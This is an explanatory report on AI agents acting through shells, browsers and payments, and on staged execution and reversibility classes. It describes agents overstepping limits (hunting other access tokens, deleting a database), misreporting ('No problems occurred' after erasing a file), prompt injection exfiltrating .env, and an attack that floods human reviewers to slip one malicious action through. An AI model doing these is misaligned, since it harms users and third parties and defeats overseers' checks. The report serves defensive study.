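# Irreversible actions by AI agents with shell, browser and payment access, and the case for staged execution

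## How agents act through shells, browsers and payments, and why this differs from unsafe text

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and running actions in a loop, using each result to choose the next action. People use agents to write and run programs, operate websites and, more recently, buy things. An agent acts with its user's authority, so it can delete the files that its user can delete and spend from the accounts that its user has opened to it. A mistake can take effect before anyone has reviewed it, and the user cannot always undo it. Staged execution is a family of remedies that aim to prevent lasting effects before an action has been checked. They split the action into preparation, checking and commit, which is the moment when an effect becomes lasting or visible to others.

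### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program around the model that carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run one operation. After a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no further tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

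The shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer, is the oldest of the three kinds of tool. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in `README.md`, the file that describes a software project. The model calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and returns the contents. This command is harmless, but the same tool would accept a command in the same format that deletes the file.

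Browser tools work similarly. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, lists 27 default operations. To complete a form, the model calls `read_page`, which returns the parts of the page, each with a label, such as `ref_3` for a text box. It can then call `form_input` to fill in that box and `left_click` to press the submit button. Other systems work from screenshots, and OpenAI's *Computer use* compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

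Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a payment tool for agents, using the purchase of a $35 book as an example. The agent creates a "spend request" with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. The customer then has 30 minutes to approve it on a website or in an app. After approval, the agent retrieves a single-use card number and enters it into the seller's checkout form. The approval step is part of Stripe's design, not the agent loop. An agent that already holds an ordinary card number could fill in the same form with its browser tool without anyone's approval, unless the harness required it.

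### What changes when output is an action

An unsafe answer from a chatbot usually does harm only after a person has read it and acted on it. A tool call takes effect without this step. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) points out that an agent can send a message or make a payment before anyone reviews its response. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that its closing response is little more than a signal that the work is over.

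The agent also acts with the user's credentials, so access controls meant to keep strangers out do little to restrict it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that run with all the privileges of the person who started them. In one example, an agent runs a routine build command on a project with a malicious component. The build reads the user's private login key and changes the user's shell settings, and the operating system allows both because the user is permitted to do them. Similarly, the browser extension presented in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* can click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in.

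Speed makes the problem worse. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a deletion that took nine seconds. A model can also return several actions in one reply, which the harness runs in order. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation. A check made only once per reply would come too late.

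Each action also changes the state that later actions depend on. If the model clicks on a text box and then types, a misplaced click can put an address or a password into the wrong field. Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch of actions at the first failure for this reason, and adds that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking. In one of the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file. A false statement in a chat changes nothing outside the conversation, but an agent that makes one after erasing a file keeps working on a disk that no longer holds what it expects.

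Finally, the harm may fall on people who had no part in the conversation, such as the recipients of an email, colleagues who share a server or readers of a public post. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), who propose classes of reversibility for agent actions in *Can You Undo It?*, observe that readers may remember a public message after it is deleted. Even a repair can hurt a third party. An agent that restores an old copy of a shared file, for example, can erase what a colleague has written since.

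### Whether refusals in text carry over to tool calls

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check the text for a refusal. Those tests would also cover agents if refusing in words reliably stopped the action. ToolEmu (2023), an early simulated test of risky tool use, used one language model to imitate the tools and another to judge the safety of the agent's behavior, but it did not score refusals in text.

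Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured both in the same runs. They tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields, from pharmaceuticals to computer infrastructure. In each field, the models had four or five mock tools that returned invented records. Each field had nine scenarios. In seven, the user asked for forbidden data or actions. Five of these used jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training, and two made the request plainly. The other two scenarios were legitimate requests. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, had three versions: one neutral, one with an added safety warning, and one that urged the model to use its tools. With further variations and three repeats of each, the study produced 17,420 usable runs.

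Fixed rules identified forbidden tool calls, and text patterns identified refusals in the model's final message. In a "GAP" case, the model attempted at least one forbidden call, but its final message contains a refusal and no personal data. The table gives results for the forbidden scenarios as percentages of runs.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral / safety warning / tools urged | GAP: neutral / safety warning / tools urged |
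|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

The safety warning helped every model, but 219 GAP cases remained, or about one run in twenty. The rates look low partly because many runs contained no refusal. When the prompt urged tool use and GPT-5.2 refused in its final message, it had attempted a forbidden call in 79.3% of those runs (211 of 266), compared with 7.2% for Claude. With the safety warning, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

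Claude's lead comes largely from not using tools, since it made no call in 74% of neutral runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only the neutral runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11 to 24% of them. The tools were mock-ups without logins or other barriers, so the study measured attempts rather than damage. The rules misfired on 3.8% of legitimate runs overall and on 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

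The scoring used the message after the last tool call, so some GAP cases may be runs in which a model fetched the data, saw what it was and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira answer that the call is itself the violation. That seems too strict for a query whose result the model doesn't share, but it is right for a deletion or a payment, which a later refusal doesn't undo.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the timing problem by giving each model matched requests in separate runs, once as plain chat and twice with tools. They counted only the harmful requests that the model had refused in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of these requests led to an unsafe call across the five open-weight models tested. Command R's low figure again reflects how seldom the model used its tools. It called one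 on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Nawal and colleagues studied seven small open-weight models whose only tool fetched web pages, and found that the models also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the cases where they called the tool on a harmful request. However, training models to refuse in plain text also reduced unsafe calls in three combinations of model and training recipe that kept harmless tool use intact.

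Cartagena and Teixeira's suggested explanation is that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the words. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this inside the models. A pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by making the model call no tool. The explanation is therefore partial at best. All three studies used models that newer releases have since overtaken, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. Whatever the rates, a safe-looking reply is poor evidence that the agent did nothing unsafe.

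*Mind the GAP* also compared runs without controls to runs in which the harness blocked forbidden calls. Blocking did not detectably change how often the models attempted such calls, though the study could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, blocking did lower the share of runs with personal data in the final text by 6 to 31 points. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning but relied on the tools' access controls to handle it, and requested four production secrets. The harness blocked the requests, which would otherwise have gone through.

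*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes speech risk (unsafe advice), attempt risk (a blocked tool call) and effect risk (a real change of state). Staged execution works between the attempt and the effect.

### Why agents take dangerous actions

These experiments mostly concern harmful requests, but agents also do damage when the request is innocent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions.

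The first problem is overeager help, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking.

Honest mistakes about scope differ because the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. In another case from the log that seems to fit, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

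In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent reads, to steer it away from its user's request. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send `.env`, where programs often keep passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation".

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but it was judging its own models at the time of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

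In all four cases, Anthropic's defense is to block the action. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, a check only has to establish whether the user authorized the deletion, not why the agent is attempting it. Authorization can still be hard to determine, particularly for overeager actions, which involve no hostile reasoning and look like ordinary problem-solving.

### The main forms of staged execution

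Designers have several ways to put a check between a tool call and its lasting effect, and they often combine them:

- A preview shows what an action would change while leaving everything as it is, as in two trial file edits by Waghmare and Sufi that left the original files intact.
- A confirmation prompt asks a person to approve one pending action before it runs, and OpenAI advises developers to place it immediately before steps such as deleting data, sending a message or confirming a payment.
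- A delay with a cancel window holds an action for a fixed time in which the user can still call it off, as some email programs do after the user presses "send".
- Staging until commit keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files or records until the user accepts them, which is how YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, treats an agent's edits.
- Undo comes after the effect and restores an earlier state, for example from a snapshot, so it depends on someone having saved that state and cannot recall what outsiders have already seen.

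## What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if the user lacks the authority or saved state needed to restore what it changed, or if restoring it would take too much time or money. The command alone rarely determines whether an action is reversible. For example, a deleted folder can be restored if the disk has hourly backups, but is permanently lost if it has none. Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents.

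### Transactions and actions that have to wait

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all, obeys the system's rules and survives later failures. In a bank transfer, for example, the debit and the credit form one transaction. The system logs the old and new values for each change. If the transfer fails halfway, the system works back through the log and restores the old values.

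Gray sorted actions by what has to happen when a transaction fails. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates. Real actions cannot be undone. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

A real action therefore has to wait until the transaction commits, which is effectively staged execution. While the transaction runs, the system only records the action in the log. Each log entry has a number, so a system that restarts after a crash can discard duplicates and avoid paying out the same cash twice.

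Once a transaction has committed, only a further transaction can change its effects. Before it commits, the system hides its updates from other transactions. Otherwise, another transaction could read the new value and commit, and undoing the original update would mean undoing that committed transaction as well.

A shell does not run commands as transactions by default. The command `rm` deletes a file at once, keeps no log of its contents and lets every other program see the result. Transactions alone would not catch most agent mistakes, because a command that deletes the wrong table usually runs without error. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) discusses transactions committed "erroneously" in this sense, where the system had no grounds to reject them and the reason to undo them became apparent later.

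### Compensation

Gray used a travel agency to illustrate the limits of transactions. The agency books flights, cars and hotel rooms, and each booking is a finished transaction at another company. If the customer cancels the trip, the agency cannot abort the bookings and has to run a compensating transaction, such as a cancellation, for each one. Gray proposed that every booking return the name and details of its compensating transaction, which the system would keep in a log that the user can read. As a last resort, the compensation could be a message asking a human for help.

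In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned this into a general design. A saga is a long transaction that a programmer has split into a sequence of smaller ones, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. They wanted speed, because a long transaction holds database resources and delays shorter ones. The drawback is that other people can see and use intermediate results before the saga finishes.

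Compensation is weaker than restoration. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Depending on its policy, the shop may give a full refund or store credit, and may or may not cancel the supplier's order or remove the customer from the list. Each result can be consistent, but none has to match the state that would have existed without the sale. Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, because aborting it would make no sense.

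Undoing one change can also damage another. Suppose an inventory lists 100 items, an agent adds 10 by mistake, and a colleague then records the sale of 3, which leaves 107. Restoring the old value of 100 erases the record of the sale, while subtracting 10 gives the correct count of 97. Gray recommended this second method, logging the size of the change instead of the old value, for quantities that people only add to or subtract from. He added that no one knew how far the method would generalize. It doesn't extend easily to text files, which agents often edit.

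### Learning and measuring reversibility

In all these designs, a programmer has to know in advance which actions can't be undone and how to compensate for the others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have tried to make the program learn this itself.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together. The forward policy performs the task, and the reset policy returns everything to the starting position. Training the reset policy also produces an estimate, Q, of how well a reset would go after any proposed action. In the simplest case, Q is the probability that the reset will succeed. If Q is below a threshold for the forward policy's next action, the program drops that action and the reset policy takes over.

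In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck, this method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated runner on a cliff, it required about a tenth as many. A higher threshold made the program more cautious. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the task took no longer to solve.

However, the program could not learn to avoid a dangerous state until it had been in that state or a similar one. That is acceptable in a simulator but not when the program is handling a company's only copy of its records. The method also treated all manual resets as equally bad, although, as Eysenbach and colleagues note, breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

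*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) allows an agent to take irreversible steps but penalizes it according to the size of their effects. At each step, the agent receives the task reward minus a penalty, β · d, where d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent making an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it has an incentive to avoid knocking over a vase on the way.

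An obvious choice for d is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′). R(x; y) measures how readily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. (In one version, R also falls with the number of steps needed.) The trouble is that any irreversible action produces the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. After the first vase, it has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead looks at every state that the agent might want to reach:

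d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x in S, the set of all states, the formula calculates how much less reachable x is than in the baseline, counting any gain as zero. It then averages the results.

For example, a room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight possible states. If all three are whole, an agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach every state. After it breaks one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven of the states, and the penalty is 0.875. Each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so in a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value,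 which could correct for this.

In one of the small grid games used to compare the measures, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to the side, which made the route slightly longer. Neither push allowed a return to the exact starting position, so unreachability penalized both equally, and the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

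The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When they used the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break. Both problems disappeared when the baseline was the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action, with an adjustment for delayed effects.

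The exact formula requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical beyond such games. A shell or a browser has no list of possible states to average over. What a person learns from reading a message would also count only if the model of the world included it.

### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi replace the calculation with a declaration. Someone writes down, for each tool, how far a user can recover from its effects and why, and the harness looks up this record before it runs a call. Their standard for exact restoration has three parts:

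- **Saved state:** a version history or a copy made before the action holds the complete earlier state.
- **Authority:** the user can already write that state back without another person's help.
- **No outside observer:** nobody outside the user's control has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, for example, may record everything an agent changed without giving the user the right to change it back. The five classes follow from these requirements.

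| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The user meets all three requirements | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access, passwords, availability and physical objects | Ask every time |
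| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: the action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act without explicit authorization |

The classes assume that a call works as intended, so the scheme does not cover malfunctioning tools. If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. An unknown tool counts as R4. The classes do not measure severity, because a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

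### A file edit, a refund, a database deletion and an email

An agent's edit to a private text file is R1 if the harness saved the old version before the edit ran and the user can write to the file. When Waghmare and Sufi made the saved copy unavailable in a test, the system treated the edit as R4 and withheld it. A copy is also not enough if a client has already acted on the edited file.

A refund is harder to classify. If a shop's agent refunds the wrong order, the refund is R3 because the shop will usually need the customer's cooperation to get the money back. It could be R2 if the customer has an account with the shop and has agreed to let the shop correct errors there. A refund can also be the remedy for a mistake. An agent's unwanted purchase is R2 if the seller will take it back for a known fee, unless the payment system's or seller's rules make the payment final. Waghmare and Sufi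 warn that having a refund command does not show that all the consequences are limited, and the supplier's order in Korth and colleagues' shop is a good example.

Deleting a database is R4 if no backup exists and R3 if only the hosting company can restore the backup. If the user can restore a complete backup without help, deleting a scratch database that nobody else uses is R1. Deleting a database that customers depend on is R3 even with such a backup, because they lose service until the restoration is complete.

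A sent email is R4 if it delivers content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A better backup would not change this classification. An email still in the outbox is not yet R4, because no one has received it.

### Reversibility of a whole task

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem, the user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. They use four classes:

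- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. A settled payment is an example.

The first label, "idempotent", is loose because the word normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a switch to "on" fits that definition, yet it changes the world. The scheme also has no equivalent of R3, so an action that needs a hosting company's help to undo would have to count as compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost.

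The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. This is reasonable for an invitation with the wrong time, but a correction cannot make recipients forget a list of salaries. R4 is the safer default for deciding what an agent may do alone, because a tool's record cannot show in advance what the message will contain.

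Zhai and colleagues derive what they call the Irreversibility Cost Principle from their classes. It describes the cost of correcting an earlier action that conflicts with new instructions. That cost is zero for an idempotent action, equal to the cost of the inverse for a reversible one, and always above zero for a compensable one. An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full. The principle follows from the definitions, so it needs no experiment. A better model cannot lower these costs after the fact, but tools with better undo functions can, and so can a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until last.

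They also define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent or reversible tools) / (number of tools available)

An agent with twelve tools, nine of them idempotent or reversible, has a ratio ρ of 0.75. This ratio counts tools, not calls, so it doesn't support the inference by Zhai and colleagues that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ) · n actions with unavoidable costs on average. An agent with nine file tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether it makes one payment or fifty, and regardless of their size.

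Zhai and colleagues tested their ideas on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks they built, such as planning an event. The user sent an instruction that contradicted the agent's first compensable or irreversible action right after the agent took it. Their method finds the earliest such action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it and replans from there, keeping all earlier work. DeepSeek-V3 acted as the agent in 144 runs per method, and a separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

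| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Compensate for everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carry on without repairing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict saved most of the work with little or no loss of quality. But the benefit depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the instruction (2.08).

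The results only partly support the ratio as a measure of how hard a task is to revise. If a lower ratio made tasks harder to revise, the method should have fallen further behind the agent that knew everything from the start. By the published scores, the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.77 as the ratio dropped from 1 to 0.75, but then narrowed to 0.44 at a ratio of 0.25. (The accompanying text gives 0.87 for that last gap, which does not match the scores.) Having no irreversible or compensable tools clearly helped, but among ratios below 1, the exact value did not reliably predict the gap.

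### How well labels hold up

A scheme of declared classes depends on accurate labels. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and drafted the labels with AI assistance. The registry puts 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore in R4. These figures count each available tool once, regardless of how often agents use it.

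Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148 and agreed with the registry on 75 (50.7%). He rated 67 tools higher and 6 lower. He made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the review was not an independent check. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, which makes the overall agreement rate a poor estimate for the whole registry.

The review agreed with the registry in 58 of 68 cases for tools labeled R0 or R4, but in only 17 of 80 for the three classes in between. Of the 31 tools labeled R1, one kept its label, 15 moved to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Errors in R1 matter most because an agent may change things in that class without asking first. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to unstated assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A reviewer who doesn't know the setting has to guess at both.

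The hints that tool makers supply are not a good substitute. MCP lets them mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as open to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes (24.5%) differed from the registry's. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 were classed as R0. The conversion could never produce R2, because no hint covers compensation. The registry is itself a draft, so these differences do not show which label was right.

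### When undo works and what it destroys

Waghmare and Sufi also ran the undo procedures. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another writer changed it afterward. Each scenario used four versions of the file with different characters and line endings. The test harness then ran three procedures for undoing the agent's edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
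|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone changed another paragraph | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone changed the same line | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

All four versions gave the same result in every case. Restoring the copy returned the file to its original state, which erased the colleague's work. A test that checked only whether the file matched the original would have counted this as a success. The sushi-snatching agent had the same flaw because it measured success against the starting state and treated everyone else's changes as damage.

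Similar problems appeared in SQLite, a small database program, and Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. In SQLite, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the user's row. In Git, the agent saved a version (a "commit") and a colleague saved another on top of it. The documented undo command steps back one version, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A simple guard prevented both losses by blocking the undo if anything had changed since the agent's action.

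Other undo commands worked only in some conditions. After an ordinary commit, the same Git command restored everything measured, but after a commit that completed a merge, it did not restore the markers Git keeps for an unfinished merge. When an agent changed a row in SQLite, a later rollback command did nothing because the tool had committed the change before it returned. The harness could reverse the change only because it had saved the old values beforehand.

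Whether an action can be reversed depends on its setting, including the saved copies, the user's rights and what other people have done since. The name of the command gives little information about these. Closing a browser tab is the clearest example. In tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. If the page had saved each edit on the user's machine, the plain text survived in all three. The registry labels closing a tab R3, but no single label can be right for all these cases.

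Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests on artificial files, usually with two or four variants each, to probe particular claims. The tests show that the failures can happen but do not measure how often they do. Later changes always came one at a time, so the tests did not cover an undo that runs while a colleague is typing.

### Disclosure

Better backups, wider permissions and careful merging can move many actions into a lower class, but not disclosure. A backup restores the user's own data, but it cannot remove information from someone else's computer or memory. Changing a leaked password makes the outsider's copy useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a leaked medical record. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let an operator lower the class of other actions for a documented reason, but never that of a disclosure.

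Disclosure is also hard to recognize from a single call. The address an agent requests can carry a secret to whoever runs the site, even though fetching a web page looks like reading. Therefore, once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

Waghmare and Sufi applied this guard to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two existing tests: AgentDojo, which exposes agents to prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. They worked out where the guard would have stopped to ask, without running the agents again. The attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link the success to a particular action. The guard would have asked about that action in all 29. A simple rule that asks before every write and never before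 a read would have done so in 18.

All 11 additional cases depend on counting web requests as a way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these requests as ordinary reading, the guard also caught 18. The result supports checking web requests after an agent has read private data, but 29 selected runs are not enough to show that the guard stops attacks in general.

The finer classes did not reduce the number of prompts. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895, both about 1.6 per run. Saving copies of files first, so that some edits became R1, would have removed only one of those prompts. 1,819 of them came from the airline, retail and telecom tests, where agents handle customers' bookings, orders and accounts, and a saved copy of a private file does not help.

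## The argument for staging, and when a check is worth its cost

Whether a guard such as Waghmare and Sufi's interrupts its user too often depends on what an interruption costs and what it is likely to prevent. The argument for staged execution rests on the same comparison. It has four premises:

1. Agents take wrong actions at some rate.
2. Users cannot repair the effects of some of these actions afterward.
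3. A check before commit catches some of them.
4. The check costs little compared with the loss it could prevent.

If all four hold for an action, the agent should prepare it and wait for a check before letting it take effect.

### Testing the premises

Even a low error rate matters in a long task. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an agent that takes 300 actions has a 26% chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Most errors are trivial, such as opening the wrong file, but some can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person outside the organization or deleting a database that has no backup.

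The premise about checks is less secure. A check catches nothing if it comes after the commit, if the reviewer approves without reading, or if the prompt leaves out the fact that makes the action wrong. In an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026), people approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on how much the prompt showed and how it was organized.

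The premise about cost is true of only some actions, so the argument can't justify checking all of them. It must include a rule for identifying the actions for which the premise is true.

### The cost rule

Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action causes a loss L that remains after any undo. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that costs c and catches a wrong action with probability q reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − q) × L but adds c. It therefore pays when

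p × q × L > c

The table applies the rule to an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong (p = 0.001) and a check that costs 50 cents.

| Loss if wrong (L) | Chance of catching it (q) | Expected loss averted | Gain after the cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.9 | $90 | $89.50 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | $10 | $9.50 |
| $50 | 0.9 | 4.5 cents | −45.5 cents |
| $50 | 0.1 | 0.5 cents | −49.5 cents |

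A good check (q = 0.9) is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds about $556, and a poor one (q = 0.1) when it exceeds $5,000. Both are therefore worth running when $100,000 is at stake, but not when only $50 is.

These inputs are guesses, but the results for very small and very large stakes don't depend on their exact values. If the agent erred ten times as often, a good check on the $50 action would still avert only 45 cents of expected loss. Actions with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars at stake are harder to decide, because a modest error in p or q can change whether a check is worthwhile.

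Fifty cents is a plausible price for a person's attention to one decision. At $60 an hour, it pays for 30 seconds of work. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took between 16 and 39 seconds, or 27 to 64 cents at that wage. The participants were volunteers with nothing else to do during the session, so someone who has to interrupt other work will lose more time.

The rule also leaves out the cost of stopping harmless actions. If a reviewer wrongly stops a share f of them, at a cost B each time, the check has to avert more than c + (1 − p) × f × B. With f = 0.1 and B = $5, this adds 50 cents, which doubles the cost of the check. A false-block rate of 10% is plausible, since Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 8 to 14% of harmless requests. However, half of the requests were unsafe, which may have made participants warier than people are in ordinary use.

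Because L is the loss left after any undo, a good backup can make a check unnecessary. If a company can restore a $100,000 database for $50 of staff time, and nobody needs the data in the meantime, L is $50. The backup can't undo a leak of the same data, so L stays high for a leak.

### How needless checks weaken the important ones

The rule treats each check separately, as if q were fixed. But one reviewer often handles all the prompts, and approval fatigue can lower q for all of them.

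Suppose an agent takes one action with $100,000 at stake and 100 reversible actions with $50 at stake each. A reviewer who sees only the important action catches an error with a probability of 0.9, which makes the check worth $90. If the agent asks about all 101 actions, the reviewer pays less attention and the probability falls to 0.1, so the important check is worth only $10. The 100 extra prompts therefore cost $50 in reviewing time and reduce the value of the important check by $80, when even full attention to them would have averted at most $4.50 in expected losses.

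The drop from 0.9 to 0.1 is an assumption chosen to show the effect. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar decline. A language model scored the risk of 125 agent actions, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowered the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

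| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything | Lowest share let through | Share of actions reviewed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 reviews | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 reviews | 39% | 22% | 72% |

Reviewing everything was never the safest policy in the simulation, because Turan built in reviewer fatigue. The simulation does not measure how quickly real people tire. The best review rates were also high because the test set was unusually dangerous, with 83 of the 125 actions labeled by Turan as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, a reviewer with the same capacity would do best reviewing a smaller share.

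An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the requests wore the reviewer down enough that the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with 50 routine actions, but it began to succeed with more than about 100.

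### The value of keeping options open

Economists studying land use made a similar argument for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent, and its consequences are uncertain. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits will develop too readily, because that comparison omits the value of being able to use better information later.

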